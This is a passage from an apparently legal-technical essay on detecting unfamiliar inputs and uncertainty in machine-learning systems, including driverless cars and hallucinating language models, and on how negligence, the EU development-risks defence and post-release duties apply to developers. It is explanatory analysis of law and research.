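The simplest remedy is a threshold on the softmax probability, so that the system abstains when its confidence is below, say, 80 percent. This takes almost no extra work, but it cannot catch an error that the model makes with 99 percent confidence. Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence before the threshold is applied. It divides every score by a number $T$, which engineers choose using familiar examples. With $T=2$, a gap of 4 between two scores becomes a gap of 2, and the confidence falls from 98 to 88 percent. Far from the training data, the gap can be so large that dividing it barely changes the confidence.

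An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. If five pedestrian detectors give probabilities of 95, 90, 60, 35 and 20 percent, the average is 60 percent, and their disagreement is a warning. Ensembles make use of underspecification, since models that learn different shortcuts tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble gives no warning if all its models learn the same shortcut, and five models need about five times the computing power of one.

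A distance-based detector flags inputs whose internal features lie far from those of the training examples. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate ones that run alongside it. A built-in detector is more efficient, but its performance depends on the model it is supposed to check.

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one. Suppose engineers set aside 99 familiar examples and record, for each, one minus the probability the model gave the correct answer. They use the 95th smallest of these numbers as a cutoff. For a new input, the system lists every answer whose number is no higher than the cutoff, and it can abstain if the list has more than one. At least 95 percent of the lists will contain the correct answer, however bad the model is, as long as the new inputs come from the same distribution as the 99 examples. Distribution shift removes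 that guarantee, and even without a shift, the 95 percent is an average. If 2 percent of pedestrians appear at night, the lists could contain the correct answer for 95.5 percent of pedestrians by day and only 70.5 percent at night.

### How well they work on unfamiliar inputs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the leading methods of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. The photographs were distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. As the distortion increased, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images but much less well on heavily distorted ones, and on the advertising data it was worse than no adjustment. Ensembles did best overall, and an ensemble of five models gave most of the benefit. A developer who checked calibration only on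 familiar data has therefore not shown that the estimates work on unfamiliar data, where they matter most.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has theoretical limits. In 2022, Fang and colleagues studied when a program that learns only from familiar inputs can be guaranteed to detect unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) continues this work. It shows that even in a case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a guarantee is possible only if the program can choose from almost every conceivable rule for separating them. A program limited to simpler rules will fail for some arrangement of unfamiliar inputs.

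Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that negative results about whether OOD detection can be learned are too pessimistic. They distinguish a strict standard, under which one amount of data must be enough for every problem, from a weaker one that lets the amount vary. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker standard. Even if no detector works for everything, a developer can test one on the inputs its product is likely to receive.

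The best recent results depend heavily on the test. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on a strong image classifier, setting each to flag 5 percent of familiar images by mistake. On eleven older collections of unfamiliar images, the best detector for each collection missed between 1.2 and 48.2 percent. The researchers then built a harder collection from 655 photographs that ImageNet had mislabeled as one of its 1,000 categories, such as a photograph of a Denison barb (a fish) labeled as an electric ray. The best detector missed 65 percent of these, and every combination of model and detector they tried missed at least 51 percent.

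These images are harder than most of what a car will encounter, because people had already mislabeled them. But they resemble the dangerous case, in which an unfamiliar object looks much like a familiar one. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare images with words, and gave them lists of things outside the 1,000 categories. On average, the models missed 75 percent of the unfamiliar images when the list came from a general dictionary, 59 percent when a language model had listed close relatives of each category, and 14 percent when the list gave the correct names. The detectors worked much better when somebody had anticipated what might appear, so class foresight makes this precaution more effective.

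Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested 22 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on images from an industrial sorting machine and concluded that such methods are not yet reliable enough for routine use. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the basic difficulty, which is that uncertainty about an input is different from unfamiliarity with it. A smudged digit, for example, can be familiar but ambiguous. Published scores can also mislead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted a category from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this error raised a detector's score from 0.326 to 0.911, where 0.5 is guessing.

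### Language models that guess

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which developers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent. Kalai and colleagues want the main existing tests to change their scoring in this way.

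Some false statements may be unavoidable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that calibrated models that predict text well must make false statements at some minimum rate, even under ideal conditions. It adds that developers use further training to reduce false statements, which makes the models somewhat less calibrated. The rate therefore depends partly on developers' choices.

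Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions (Artificial Analysis, 2025). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives October 2026 rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives rates for OpenAI's next models of 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

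A range from 4 to 59 percent is good evidence that a developer can make a leading model guess less. It does not show that doing so is free. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50 percent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15 percent, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent correctly and had a rate of 51 percent. For every 1,000 questions, that means:

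| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 |

GPT-6 Astra gave 130 more right answers than Argon and 114 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are about equally useful. The firm's overall scores for them were nearly the same. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, as it might in a question about drug doses, Argon is clearly better.

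Comparisons at equal accuracy are better evidence of a feasible alternative. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39 percent of questions correctly, but GPT-5's rate was 81 percent and Grok 4's was 64 percent. OpenAI could not easily claim that a model as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol had to have a rate of 92 percent, though it could argue that the methods behind the improvement did not exist when it released that model. Timing also matters for the Gemini models, because in late October Google was still offering them only to selected users.

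The rates are an incomplete measure, since a model that refused every question would score a perfect zero. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate, 1 percent, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models get one attempt at each of the current test's 3,000 questions and have no tools, although many products let a model search the web. The rates also depend on which questions are included. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, and Argon's rate on the new set was 4 percent instead of 15. The test covers only factual questions, so a low rate would not show that a model abstains when an unfamiliar situation calls for a decision.

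### False alarms

Suppose a car's detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar camera frames and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames, 100 are unfamiliar and 999,900 are familiar. The detector gives

$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \text{ true alarms and } 999{,}900 \times 0.05 \approx 50{,}000 \text{ false ones}$$

Only about one alarm in 527 is true. If the camera records ten frames a second, the million frames cover about 28 hours of driving, and a false alarm sounds every two seconds. No passenger would tolerate a car that braked at each one, and a human supervisor would soon stop paying attention. False alarms would outnumber true ones unless the detector flagged fewer than about 1 in 10,000 familiar frames.

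Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the system responds. If the frames were independent, requiring five would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million, and still catch 77 percent of unfamiliar objects that stayed in view for five frames. But consecutive frames look alike, so a shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next. Stricter control of false alarms also often delays detection, according to *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), which presents a method for monitoring the sequence of errors a car makes in predicting other vehicles' paths. At highway speed, about 30 meters per second, a car travels 15 meters in five frames, and Uber's one-second delay in Tempe shows how dangerous waiting can be.

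The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Emergency braking on a highway can cause a crash, easing off the accelerator delays the trip by a few seconds, and saving the frame for engineers to review later does almost no harm. A detector that is too unreliable to control the brakes may still be good enough to collect examples for the next round of training. It is also easier to detect one known problem, as Tesla's detector for poor camera visibility does, than to detect anything unfamiliar.

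False alarms are a smaller problem where unfamiliar inputs are more common. Suppose 1 scan in 100 at a hospital comes from an unfamiliar type of scanner, and the detector is as accurate as the one in the car. In 10,000 scans, it gives 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about one alarm in six is true. If a radiologist charges $20 to read each flagged scan, the hospital pays $11,800, and it might well save that much by avoiding one serious misdiagnosis.

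### The Carroll Towing test

*United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the gravity $L$ of the resulting injury, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

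$$B < P \times L$$

Most precautions reduce the probability of harm without eliminating it, so $P$ should be the size of that reduction. Judges seldom ask juries to do this arithmetic, but it helps organize the evidence.

Suppose each car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a $10 million loss because of an unfamiliar input. The expected loss is $100 per car per year. A detector that cuts the risk by 60 percent prevents $60 of it. If the detector costs $50 per car per year, it passes the test and leaving it out looks negligent. But if false alarms cost another $20 in delays, minor collisions and lost customers, the total burden is $70 and the detector fails the test.

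| Assumptions | Loss prevented | Burden | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector costs $50, no false alarms | $60 | $50 | Yes |
| False alarms cost $20 | $60 | $70 | No |
| False alarms cost $20, and accidents are twice as likely | $120 | $70 | Yes |
| A higher alarm threshold cuts the reduction to 55 percent and false-alarm costs to $3 | $55 | $53 | Yes |
| No false alarms, but another precaution has already halved the risk | $30 | $50 | No |

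The third row shows why developers should be cautious about relying on predicted failure rates. Developers seldom know the rate of a rare failure to within a factor of two, and Cruise's estimate of the rate for its own fault spanned a factor of ten. A developer whose calculation depends on a precise rate should be able to explain where that rate came from.

The fourth row matters when a developer says it abandoned a detector because of false alarms. Engineers can adjust any detector's threshold, so one bad setting does not show that all settings were bad. The last row helps a developer that already takes another precaution. If keeping its cars off eastbound highways at sunrise prevents half the expected loss, the detector can prevent only 60 percent of the remaining $50.

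A developer needs evidence for the 60 percent figure. A detector that catches 80 percent of dangerous inputs, in a car that has time to react to three-quarters of those alarms, prevents 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent of the accidents. If the detector catches only 35 percent, as the best one did for the strong classifier on the mislabeled photographs, it prevents about 26 percent of the accidents, or $26 of loss. The developer could then reasonably spend the $50 on something else.

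### When leaving it out looks unreasonable

The case against the developer is strongest when the system can abstain easily and safely. A diagnostic tool can pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist, and a chatbot can decline to give a dose. If the software already computes a confidence figure that would have exposed many errors, it is hard to see what burden could justify hiding it from doctors to make the product look more decisive. The case is much weaker for a driverless car at highway speed, because stopping is dangerous and nobody may be ready to take over. The car still needs some way to reach a safe state, however, and Hodge and colleagues point out that adding a detector affects the design of the whole system. A court should therefore consider what the precaution would have cost during the car's design, since adding it later may cost far more.

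Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set a numerical target at the start, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. A developer has a good defense for rejecting detectors, even ones that might have helped, if it set such a target, tested several detectors on realistic unfamiliar inputs and recorded its reasons. A developer that tested only on familiar data, or never measured false alarms, has little basis for saying the detectors would have raised too many.

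Investigators can also run the accident input through the detectors that were available when the developer made its decision. They should set the thresholds beforehand using familiar inputs, because someone who adjusts a detector afterward can make almost any of them flag the accident. If a reasonable detector at a workable threshold flags the input early enough for the car to stop, the injured person has evidence of both breach and causation. If the model was 99 percent confident in the wrong answer and the detectors don't flag the input, the precaution would not have prevented this accident, and a claim based on leaving it out should fail even if the developer was careless.

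## Applying the development-risks defense in product liability

An injured person who cannot show that a developer was careless may still have a product-liability claim if the product was defective. In the European Union, a developer that says nobody could have foreseen the failure can avoid liability under the development-risks defense if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not reveal the defect.

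The original version of the development-risks defense is Article 7(e) of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), a European law that each member state has to write into its own national law. The directive makes producers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, and treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. To use the defense, the producer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product. In a negligence claim, by contrast, the injured person has to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

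### Whose knowledge counts

The European Court of Justice set the standard in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute asked whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. The court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not cite a British judgment that read the statute that way. But it held that the relevant knowledge under Article 7(e) includes the most advanced in any field, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the producer knew. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's Advocate General had given research published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria, as an example of inaccessible knowledge.

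Most research on distribution shift is free online, so a carmaker cannot defend itself by saying that its engineers hadn't read it or that other carmakers don't test for such shifts. A rival's private crash logs probably don't count as accessible knowledge.

A danger can also be discoverable before anyone has discovered it. In *Doughty*, nobody knew that the asbestos-cement cover would make the molten cyanide erupt until experiments after the accident, and the negligence claim failed. If the worker could have sued the cover's maker under the directive, the maker would have had to prove that the methods of the time could not have revealed the danger. That defense would probably have failed if heating a piece of the material would have revealed it. Similarly, a model's shortcut is discoverable if a familiar kind of stress test would expose it, even if no developer has run the test.

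### Infected blood and exploding bottles

Courts have already dealt with producers who knew of a danger but could not tell which item carried it. *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), an English High Court decision, concerned 114 people who caught hepatitis C from transfusions from March 1988 onward. Doctors knew of this risk, but for part of the period scientists had not identified the virus. According to a summary by BIICL, a London research institute, no screening test existed until 1989. The blood authority argued that it could not have discovered the defect in any particular bag.

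Mr Justice Burton rejected the defense, holding that a producer that knows of a risk, or should know of it from accessible information, "continues to produce and supply at his own risk", even if it cannot identify the dangerous items. The authority's obligation to supply hospitals made no difference. The authority had class foresight but not instance foresight, and class foresight was enough to defeat the defense. Burton allowed that a producer might use the defense once, for a problem nobody yet knew about, but not after information about the problem became accessible. The government decided not to seek leave to appeal, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001).

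Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), had reached a similar result in *VI ZR 158/94* (1995). A nine-year-old girl was picking up a bottle of mineral water when it exploded and injured her eye. The bottler had inspected its bottles by eye and by machine and tested them under pressure, and the lower court thought that a hairline crack had unavoidably escaped these checks. The BGH held that the defense would not apply even if nobody could have detected the crack. The industry had long known that such bottles can explode, and the defense covers only dangers in a product's design that nobody could have recognized, not manufacturing faults in individual items.

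The two courts differ slightly, because Burton would let a producer use the defense for a previously unknown kind of manufacturing fault. BIICL's *Bundesgerichtsgof, 9/5/1995* criticizes the BGH for deciding the scope of a European defense without referring the question to the European Court of Justice. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, largely agrees with the BGH. In a case about a cap that flew off a mineral-water bottle, the central question for the court was whether anyone could have recognized that the product's property was dangerous (OGH, 1997). The OGH later denied the defense to a maker that merely could not detect a faulty item.

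### An airbag that misread the road

Every copy of a released model is the same, whereas individual blood bags and bottles differ. A copy that fails on an unfamiliar input is no different from the other copies, so the closest precedent is a case about a car whose sensors misread an ordinary event.

In April 2003, two side airbags in a BMW went off without a crash. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved edge of the road, and that the airbags had injured an artery in his neck and caused a stroke. According to the court's expert, heavy knocks to the underside of the car had produced vibrations very similar to those of a crash.

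BMW had recalled an earlier model in 1999 after airbags misfired in Mexico and the United States, and had changed the control software. The car in this case had an even newer version of the software. The lower court thought this further change entitled BMW to trust that the danger was gone. It also found that BMW learned only in August 2000 that the airbags in this car could misfire. The car was already on the road by then, and BMW had just received a federal research institute's report on 692 accidents with suspected airbag malfunctions.

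BGH's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009) overturned that decision. The court held that the defense requires "the underlying general risk of defects that comes with the chosen design" (in translation) to have been undiscoverable, rather than the concrete defect that caused the damage. BMW knew that side airbags with electronic sensors could misfire in this series of cars, and its mistaken belief that new software had fixed the problem did not give it the defense. The lower court was also wrong to focus on when BMW received the report, because the test is whether the information was objectively available. The BGH sent the case back for further findings, so the judgment did not establish that BMW was liable.

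A developer that retrains a pedestrian detector after repeated night-time misses and wrongly assumes the problem is fixed is in much the same position as BMW. Outside approval doesn't help either. BGH (2013) refused the defense to the maker of a water heater that had an official safety mark and had passed a spot check. Burckhardt (2013), a commentary on that ruling, reproduces the court's statement that what the maker's hired inspectors could have known is also irrelevant.

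### What this means for unfamiliar inputs

The developer of the driverless car that hit an overturned truck at sunrise could not have discovered in advance that its software would miss that particular truck. But it could have discovered that the software sometimes misses unusual stationary objects, so the defense fails on both the English and the German reading.

A developer might argue that it knew its cars missed obstacles at sunrise, but that nobody could have known why until researchers found the shortcut. The blood case suggests that this argument would fail too, because the authority was liable for infections that occurred before scientists had identified the virus. A newly discovered mechanism supports the defense only if it creates a danger that nobody had reason to suspect.

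Nguyen and colleagues may have found a previously unknown failure mechanism in 2014, when they showed that neural networks could confidently assign meaningless patterns to familiar categories. Suppose a company sold a door lock in 2010 that used a neural network to recognize faces, and an intruder opened it with a printed pattern of static and injured the resident. The company could argue that nobody knew in 2010 that this could happen, but it could not make that argument about a lock it sold in 2016. The resident would reply that people already knew face recognition sometimes accepted the wrong person. The court would then have to decide whether the static was a new danger or a new way for a known danger to occur.

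In the decided cases, the known risk was specific: side airbags might misfire without a crash, or a transfusion might transmit hepatitis. The equivalent for the truck is a collision with an unusual stationary object. Developers may object that excluding known risks makes the defense worthless, because everyone knows that models make mistakes, but that risk is more general than the ones in those cases. Neither judgment gives a precise rule for how general the description of the risk should be, so lawyers will have the same dispute here as in negligence.

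A developer whose development-risks defense fails can still win the case if the car was not defective. Under the BGH's approach to design, this depends on which safety measures were ready for use and reasonable in cost, and the maker is expected to do more when lives are at risk. A car that misses only 5 in 1,000 unusual obstacles might not count as defective if it could not reasonably have been made to miss fewer.

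Burton excluded such questions and asked instead what safety the public is entitled to expect, partly by comparing the product with others on the market. He gave no weight to what doctors knew about infected blood, because they had seldom told their patients. A developer that publishes its model's miss rate is therefore in a better position than one that discusses it only with other engineers, although a warning does not waive the injured person's rights. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned what counts as a defect rather than the development-risks defense, another English judge disagreed with Burton and allowed courts to consider how easily the producer could have avoided the risk.

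### Software and later discoveries under the new directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) reports. That wording left products first sold on that day under neither directive until a correction in May 2026. Courts will apply both directives for years because the 1985 directive still covers older products.

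The new directive counts software as a product, which ends a long argument about whether the old one did. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The defense is now in Article 11(1)(e). It depends on the state of knowledge when the manufacturer released the product "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply software updates, so a connected car may stay within its control for years.

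Suppose a company sells a car in January 2027. In March 2028, researchers publish a previously unsuspected danger: a certain kind of flickering headlight makes the car's type of detector miss pedestrians. The car hits someone in June 2029, and the company could have updated it at any time before then. The defense might succeed under the 1985 wording, because only knowledge from January 2027 would count. Under the new wording, the 2028 discovery should defeat it. The company might argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date, but that reading would make the words about control redundant.

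The new directive also addresses learning machines like those Matthias described. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. One of the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes. So if an elevator learns behavior that strands passengers, its maker cannot defend itself simply by showing that it never programmed that behavior.

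Producers have a separate defense if the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes this defense when the defect is due to software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. If the elevator's maker could still update the software, it could not avoid liability by showing that the software learned the behavior after installation. Article 11(2) does not limit the development-risks defense, which can still apply to a defect in software or an update if nobody could have discovered the defect.

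### Evidence and presumptions

Under the new directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could stop a developer from handing over millions of unexplained log entries.

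The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not disclose evidence that the court orders it to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Driving into an overturned truck in clear weather may well count as an obvious malfunction. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

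Some claimants will still be unable to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, because the technology is too complex. The court must then presume what they cannot prove, if they show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They do not apply to the development-risks defense, which the company has to prove anyway.

### Differences between countries

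The 1985 directive allowed member states to exclude the defense, and Burton noted that Luxembourg and Finland had done so. Under Article 18 of the new directive, a state can keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the European Commission by December 9, 2026. It can also introduce a new exclusion for specific categories of product, if the exclusion serves the public interest and is proportionate. A country could therefore exclude the defense only for driverless cars.

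Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the new directive into national law. Germany scheduled its parliamentary vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition's statement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that parliament passed the law that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules cover apps and AI systems from December 9. Lawyers in other member states need to check whether their country met the deadline, because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Great Britain is outside the EU and keeps its 1987 statute, including the wording that the Commission challenged.

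### The American rules

American lawyers use the term "state of the art" for similar questions, and it can mean either what was knowable about a danger or what was technically possible. Comment m to section 2 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) concerns the first meaning. Where a risk may have been unforeseeable, as with a new drug, the injured person has to show that manufacturers knew or should have known of it. The comment adds that a seller is responsible for what reasonable testing would have revealed, even if the seller didn't do that testing.

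New Jersey's Supreme Court tried a stricter rule in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). Workers made ill by asbestos said that the manufacturers should have warned them, and the manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The court refused to allow this defense. It wanted manufacturers to spread the cost of injuries through their prices and to have a reason to invest in safety research. It also wanted to spare juries long disputes over what scientists could have known decades earlier.

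Two years later, the same court largely retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that had discolored a child's teeth. The court held the manufacturer only to what was knowable when it sold the drug, but required it to prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available at the time. The court also limited *Beshada* to its own facts.

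| Rule | Who must prove what was knowable | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive | Producer | The most advanced accessible knowledge at release |
| 2024 directive | Producer | The same, extended to the period of the maker's control |
| Comment m | Injured person | What manufacturers knew, or reasonable testing would have shown, at the time of sale |
| *Beshada* | Nobody | What was knowable is irrelevant |
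| *Feldman* | Manufacturer | What was reasonably available at the time of sale |

For the overturned truck, these rules give much the same answer on foreseeability, since reasonable tests would reveal that the car sometimes misses unusual obstacles. The answers could differ for a danger described only in a specialized paper from another field. Under the European directives, that paper would defeat the defense if it was accessible, whereas an American jury might decide that a reasonable manufacturer would not have found it. The result in the United States also depends on which test for a design defect the state uses.

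### Would removing the defense deter innovation?

Burton accepted that Article 7(e) was meant to avoid discouraging innovation. The argument is that a company can include the estimated cost of a known danger in its price, but not the cost of a danger nobody has imagined. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives developers some support, arguing that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only when an AI system is in use, and that the probability and severity of such harms are also unknown. Software makes the problem worse because a newly discovered flaw may be in every copy. An insurer that could cover occasional accidents might not want to cover 100,000 cars that could all fail in the same week.

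Courts already read the defense so narrowly, however, that removing it would change little for ordinary failures under distribution shift. Suppose a company has 100,000 cars and expects 20 injuries a year from known classes of failure, at an average cost of $500,000. If the cars are defective and the company has to pay for all the injuries, it pays $10 million a year, or $100 per car. The defense would not reduce that amount. It affects only the cost of unknown dangers, and nobody can say whether that is $1 per car or $1,000.

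Keeping the defense could also discourage useful research. A single company cannot benefit from ignoring accessible knowledge, but an industry might benefit if no company pays for the studies that would reveal a danger. This was part of the reasoning in *Beshada*. But a small company may be unable to pay for such studies and may leave the market instead.

The experience of countries without the defense is weak evidence about how the defense affects innovation. Luxembourg and Finland are small markets, and a Finnish company that sells in Germany can use the defense there. Excluding the defense in one country may therefore affect which products companies sell in that country more than it affects where they invent them.

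*Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* notes that Germany's separate strict-liability system for licensed medicines has no development-risks defense. Germany still has a large pharmaceutical industry, so the lack of a defense need not destroy innovation. But German law caps this liability and requires companies to arrange financial cover for it. Similar cover may be hard to find for software, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to insurance brokers, warns that Germany's new product liability law may leave gaps in existing policies.

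The innovation argument is therefore a poor reason to excuse failures of a known class. It is stronger for dangers that nobody could have discovered, but excusing the developer leaves the loss with the injured person, who usually knows even less about the danger and has less money to cover the loss. Tran looks to vaccine-injury and nuclear-accident schemes as models for sharing such losses, and the new directive lets member states compensate people who cannot recover damages from anyone, preferably without using public money.

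## Judging what the developer did after reports from the field

A field report is information about a failure or near miss that reaches the developer after release, such as a crash log, a customer's complaint or a video on the local news. Once the developer has received one, it can hardly call the next failure of that kind unforeseeable, even if nobody could have discovered the danger before release. The dispute is then about what the developer did with the report.

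A single report shows that a type of failure can happen but leaves its rate very uncertain. Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million miles when one of its cars first runs over a fire hose. The best estimate is one such event per 50 million miles, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 9 million miles to one per 2 billion. Earlier events may also have gone unnoticed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) began with a single news report from Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

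### What a careful developer does with a report

| Step | What the developer does | Sign that it skipped the step |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathers logs, complaints and outcomes | Nobody can say how many similar failures there were |
| Triage | Ranks reports by the harm that could have followed | Staff closed near misses because nobody was hurt |
| Reproduce | Reruns the failing version on the recorded input | Engineers changed the software without finding a cause |
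| Search for siblings | Looks through its logs for the same kind of failure | Outsiders find the other cases |
| Restrict use | Keeps the system out of the dangerous conditions until a fix is ready | Use continued unchanged in the meantime |
| Warn | Tells users what can fail and what to do | Advertisements contradict the warning |
| Update | Installs the fix on every affected copy | Nobody knows which copies have it |
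| Retest | Tries the fix on the original failure, its siblings and tasks that used to work | The failure returns, or a new one starts |

The order of these steps can change. After the San Antonio flood, for example, Waymo restricted use the same day, before it had a fix. Skipping a step isn't always careless, since a company with millions of users cannot reproduce every complaint.

### What the law requires after release

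Section 10 of the American Restatement on products liability makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned, though not every state accepts this duty. Liability depends on whether the seller knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether it could identify the people at risk and assume they were unaware, whether a warning could reach and help them, and whether the risk justified the burden of warning them. A maker of connected cars will seldom have trouble reaching people, because it can put a message on every car's screen.

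Section 11 is narrower, requiring a seller to recall a product only if a government order specifically demands it, though a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. Under the comments to section 10, constantly monitoring products in the field is usually too great a burden to require, except for drugs and medical devices. A seller with grounds for suspicion may still have to investigate. The argument about burden is less persuasive for a car that sends its maker data automatically.

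German law expects more of manufacturers. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) requires them to monitor their products after sale, both by collecting complaints and by looking for problems themselves. In a 1986 case about a Honda motorcycle, the court extended this duty to dangers from other companies' accessories. A developer whose model runs inside another company's software is in a similar position. But in a 2008 case about nursing beds, the court held that a manufacturer does not always have to pay for repairs, because a warning may be enough to protect people.

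Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hinder the search for causes. Both articles have little practical effect until a system counts as high-risk. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

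In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting a serious crash, such as one that kills somebody or involves a pedestrian, from one day to five. The order does not cover near misses or traffic violations, so it did not require Waymo to report a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

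Companies can also keep parts of their reports from the public. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so other developers cannot learn from them, though NHTSA can still investigate.

### Tesla's low-visibility detector

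Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Tesla system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It added a detector meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras. Tesla therefore knew that cameras could fail this way before it received any field reports, and the reports were evidence that the detector did not work well enough.

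| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 28, 2023 | A Tesla using FSD kills a pedestrian |
| June 27, 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| June 28, 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the detector |
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens an inquiry covering four crashes and 2.4 million cars |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis of nine crashes and 3.2 million cars |

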